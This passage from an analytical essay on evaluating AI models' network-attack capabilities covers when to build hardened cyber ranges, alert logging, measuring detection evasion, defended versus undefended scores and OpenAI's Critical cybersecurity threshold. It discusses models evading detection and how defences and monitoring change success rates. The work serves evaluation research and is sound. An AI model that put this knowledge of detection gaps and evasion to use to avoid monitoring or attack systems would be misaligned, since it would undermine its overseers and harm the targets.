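Planning around the latest trend might not have saved Zero Energy either. CursDeGuvernare reports that AISI repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and that progress still exceeded them.

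### Is building early worth the cost?

If Zero Energy had been ready in April, AISI could have tested that spring's models on it and seen when one first succeeded, though the range would have been no harder to break into. AISI can still learn some of this by running older models now, if their developers keep them available. But the results will come too late for decisions made before those models were released.

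The main risk of building a range early is that the builders guess wrong about what the next models will find difficult. They might spend months building long attack paths when the next models' weakness is avoiding detection. A finished range also needs regular patching until it is used, or it will come to resemble a neglected company's network instead of a well-run one.

Automation could reduce the build time. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes AI agents that build networks out of existing software environments, each with a known vulnerability. The agents use real attacks to work out what each vulnerability requires and what it gives an attacker. They then link vulnerabilities into chains and check that each chain works from start to finish. The agents produced 1,148 ranges from 287 attack chains, four per chain. In tests, models had trouble extending their access after the initial break-in.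 They did better with more information about the task, and larger networks took more interaction to attack.

*RangeFactory* addresses the shortage of undefended ranges well, and its many targets make it easier to tell whether a model's success is confined to one network. It does less to address the delay with Zero Energy. It concentrates on publicly known vulnerabilities in linear chains, so each range has a planned route. Hardening a network and having specialists review its design takes different work, and AISI's builders missed a router error even after five months.

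Adding AI defenders to an existing range may be quicker than building a new one. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect these defenders to keep the range difficult as models improve, which would also reduce how much rebuilding evaluators have to do. But the range would still become too easy if a new model improved much more as an attacker than as a defender.

Evaluators can also add controls that can be switched on and off to ranges they already have. By May 2026, AISI had a model that completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. At about that success rate, a paired test of a control that halves success costs only about $7,000. The Last Ones with such controls would have been a much easier target than Zero Energy, but it would have provided a success rate for the same network without the added defences, which Zero Energy lacks.

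An evaluator with enough staff should build a new hardened range, to test whether models can beat a strong configuration, and also add defences that can be switched on and off to an old range, to measure how much each control contributes. If there were only enough staff for one, I would start with the switchable defences, unless someone has to judge soon whether a model can attack hardened networks.

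### Logging from the first run

Logging should come first because a missing log is hard to replace. An evaluator can usually run a paired experiment later, on the same range and with a better model. But if a developer withdraws a model before anyone has recorded the alerts it triggers, nobody can find out how noisy it was.

The logs are also useful long before attacks succeed. When attackers can retry, detection reduces a weak attacker's chances of success proportionally more than a strong one's. Evasion tasks don't need a high baseline on a range either, because each tests a single skill.

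Alerts from failing runs may be a poor guide to later, successful attacks, so an evaluator shouldn't use the alert rate of a model that never succeeds to predict its successor's. The early logs are still useful for checking whether the monitoring works at all before an important test.

Another objection is that sorting the alerts and estimating false alarms takes work. An evaluator without the resources for this can keep the raw records and analyse them only when a model starts to succeed.

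Each run also has to begin on a clean copy of the range. In RAND's tests, one model used progress that another model had already made on the target. Sperisen and colleagues point out that real attackers could do the same on systems that a company has only partly repaired. In an evaluation, the second model would have a higher success rate and show less activity in the log than it would have on a clean copy.

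### Keeping defences out of capability scores

The main argument for keeping defences out of capability scores is that scores vary with the defenders' skill, as Sperisen and colleagues concede. Testing against an undefended target removes that variation. It also tends to err on the side of caution, since most defences can only lower the score.

AISI makes a similar choice when it measures time horizons. It limits models to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold. AISI acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but it allows comparisons over time. Without the token limit, the strongest models succeed too often for AISI to calculate their horizons. Scores against undefended targets are also artificial but useful for following a trend.

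The score is misleading when people treat it as a measure of danger. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that a risk assessment has to cover what could go wrong, how often it is likely to happen and how bad the consequences would be. A capability test identifies something that could go wrong, but only partly shows how often it would happen. That also depends on whether the capability saves attackers money, lets them attack more victims at once, requires little expertise, and helps them get past existing defences or at least doesn't make them easier to catch.

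Their main example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Language models write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. An industry group that tracks phishing recorded a sharp fall that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited attackers, though they allow for other explanations, such as slow adoption. Data from 2023 also can't show what attackers do with the much stronger models of 2026.

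The same could be true of network attacks. If the risk of getting caught is what holds an attacker back, a rise in the success rate against undefended targets from 60% to 90% might change little in practice. A modest improvement in evasion could matter more, and an evaluator who never measures detection would miss it.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tried their framework on a small test, for which they wrote 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were willing to answer at least 90% of them, and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. The researchers judged the risk to be only moderate, because the answers mostly sped up known techniques and were of limited use to complete beginners. They saw no reason to think that such help would make attackers better at avoiding defences. That judgement was untested, and tests of evasion could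 check it.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also discuss the strongest objection to their argument, which is that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad tests act as an early warning even when attackers have no immediate use for what the tests measure. They accept that their framework is incomplete, but answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities somehow. Later events support the objection to some extent. Well before Zero Energy was ready, tests on undefended ranges showed that models were improving quickly.

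They advise researchers either to assess the real-world risk properly or to limit their claims to technical capability and say so. An evaluator can therefore publish p_u to compare models and p_d to describe what happens against particular defences, as long as nobody presents p_u alone as an estimate of risk.

The objection about comparability is also much weaker for fixed defences, because an evaluator can restore them to the same configuration for every model. Scores against live defenders belong in a separate series labelled with the defender used.

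### What OpenAI's threshold requires

A developer that defines a threshold in terms of hardened targets has to include defences in its tests. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. It also reaches that level if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention.

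A low success rate on undefended ranges isn't enough to rule out the Critical level. The condition about unknown flaws concerns individual systems, and a model could be excellent at finding such flaws but still fail a 32-step attack on a network. The upper-bound argument doesn't apply, because it compares the same target with and without defences. To use it, the developer would need to show that the model fails against undefended versions of the critical systems themselves. For a product such as a browser, which always comes with protections, that may be a less useful test than attacking it as shipped.

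OpenAI's evidence in September was mostly about finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on *ExploitBench*, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material before. So it assembled 20 serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that had become public between June and August. Astra took control far more often on these than GPT-5.6 Sol did, with far fewer tokens, and used two previously unknown flaws. Expert-led tests on a hardened browser and operating system provided more direct evidence. Zero Energy, in which the models had to plan and carry out a whole attack on a network, is closer to the other condition.

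Neither condition includes a defender who responds, so a model could reach the Critical level even if a competent security team would catch it every time. This is reasonable for a threshold that triggers precautions, since many targets have no such team, but it means that a company can't tell from a Critical designation whether its own team could cope.

### An illustrative staged rule

An evaluator could combine these positions by adding each kind of defence at a different point. The levels in the rule below are illustrative, and an evaluator with more money or less time should change them.

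| When | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|
| From the first run | Logs alerts without blocking anything and keeps the raw records |
| When the best model completes more than half of the milestones on average | Starts building the next, harder range |
| When the lower confidence bound on p_u exceeds 20% | Runs paired tests with fixed defences off and on |
| When the two best models each have a lower bound above 50% with fixed defences on, and their success rates can't be told apart | Adds live defenders |

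The halfway mark for building a replacement range is based on the earlier growth estimate. If the horizon grows 2.1 times in five months, a model that can complete just under half of a range today should be able to complete all of it by the time a replacement is ready. This assumes that the trend continues and that half the milestones represent about half the work, and neither assumption is certain.

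The 20% level for paired tests comes from the earlier sample-size table, in which detecting a control that halves that success rate costs about $34,000. The lower bound is the lowest success rate that the results leave plausible, with 95% confidence. Using it instead of the measured rate reduces the risk of committing to a test that turns out to need far more runs.

#### No successes in ten runs

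Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten runs on The Last Ones, so its lower bound is zero and the evaluator would not run paired tests. Logging would already be under way. The model averaged 16 of 32 steps, exactly half, so the evaluator would be about to start building a new range even though the model had never finished an attack. If the model had averaged only five steps over its ten failed runs, the evaluator would have no such reason to build one.

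#### Three successes in ten runs

In its first result on the same range, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. Construction should begin at once, but paired tests would have to wait because the lower bound on p_u is only about 9%. Detecting a halving would take about 120 runs on each side if the true rate were 30%, but about 500 if it were 9%.

The evaluator could reduce this uncertainty with 50 more undefended runs, for about $4,250. If the model kept succeeding 30% of the time, it would have 18 successes in 60 runs, and the lower bound would rise to just over 20%. Those 60 runs could serve as half of the undefended side of the paired experiment if the setup stayed the same. The evaluator should fix the number of extra runs in advance, because stopping as soon as the bound passes 20% would overstate the model's success rate.

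The newer checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which puts the lower bound on its success rate at about 30%, so the rule would have allowed paired tests on The Last Ones from May 2026.

#### Twelve successes in twelve runs

With fixed defences on, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times on Zero Energy, which puts the lower bound on its success rate at about 78%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes also put its success rate well above 50%, and the two models' rates can't be told apart. Under the rule, the evaluator would therefore add live defenders.

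The router error complicates this, because on a corrected range the models might succeed only some of the time, and the fixed defences might be enough to tell them apart again. AISI's planned tests on that range would show whether live defenders are needed for that. Live defenders are needed anyway to find out whether a security team could stop the attack, so preparation for them shouldn't wait for the corrected results.

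#### Would the rule have been fast enough?

Under this rule, AISI would have started building the new range in April 2026 at the latest, when Mythos Preview passed the halfway mark. A five-month build would have finished in September, no earlier than AISI appears to have managed, because starting at the halfway mark leaves no spare time even if the 4.7-month trend holds. If the doubling time fell by half, to about 2.4 months, the horizon would grow more than fourfold during the build, and construction would have to start before models had completed a quarter of the milestones.

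The trigger for live defenders has the same weakness, since it comes only when the evaluator already needs them. Setting up a live defender takes time, but the evaluator could do it while the paired tests are running.

The Jakarta Post reports that AISI said in December it had seen no evidence that the acceleration would slow down. While that remains true, it seems better to start building ranges when models reach a quarter of the milestones rather than half. Some ranges would then go unused for a few months, but others would be ready before the models they were built to test.
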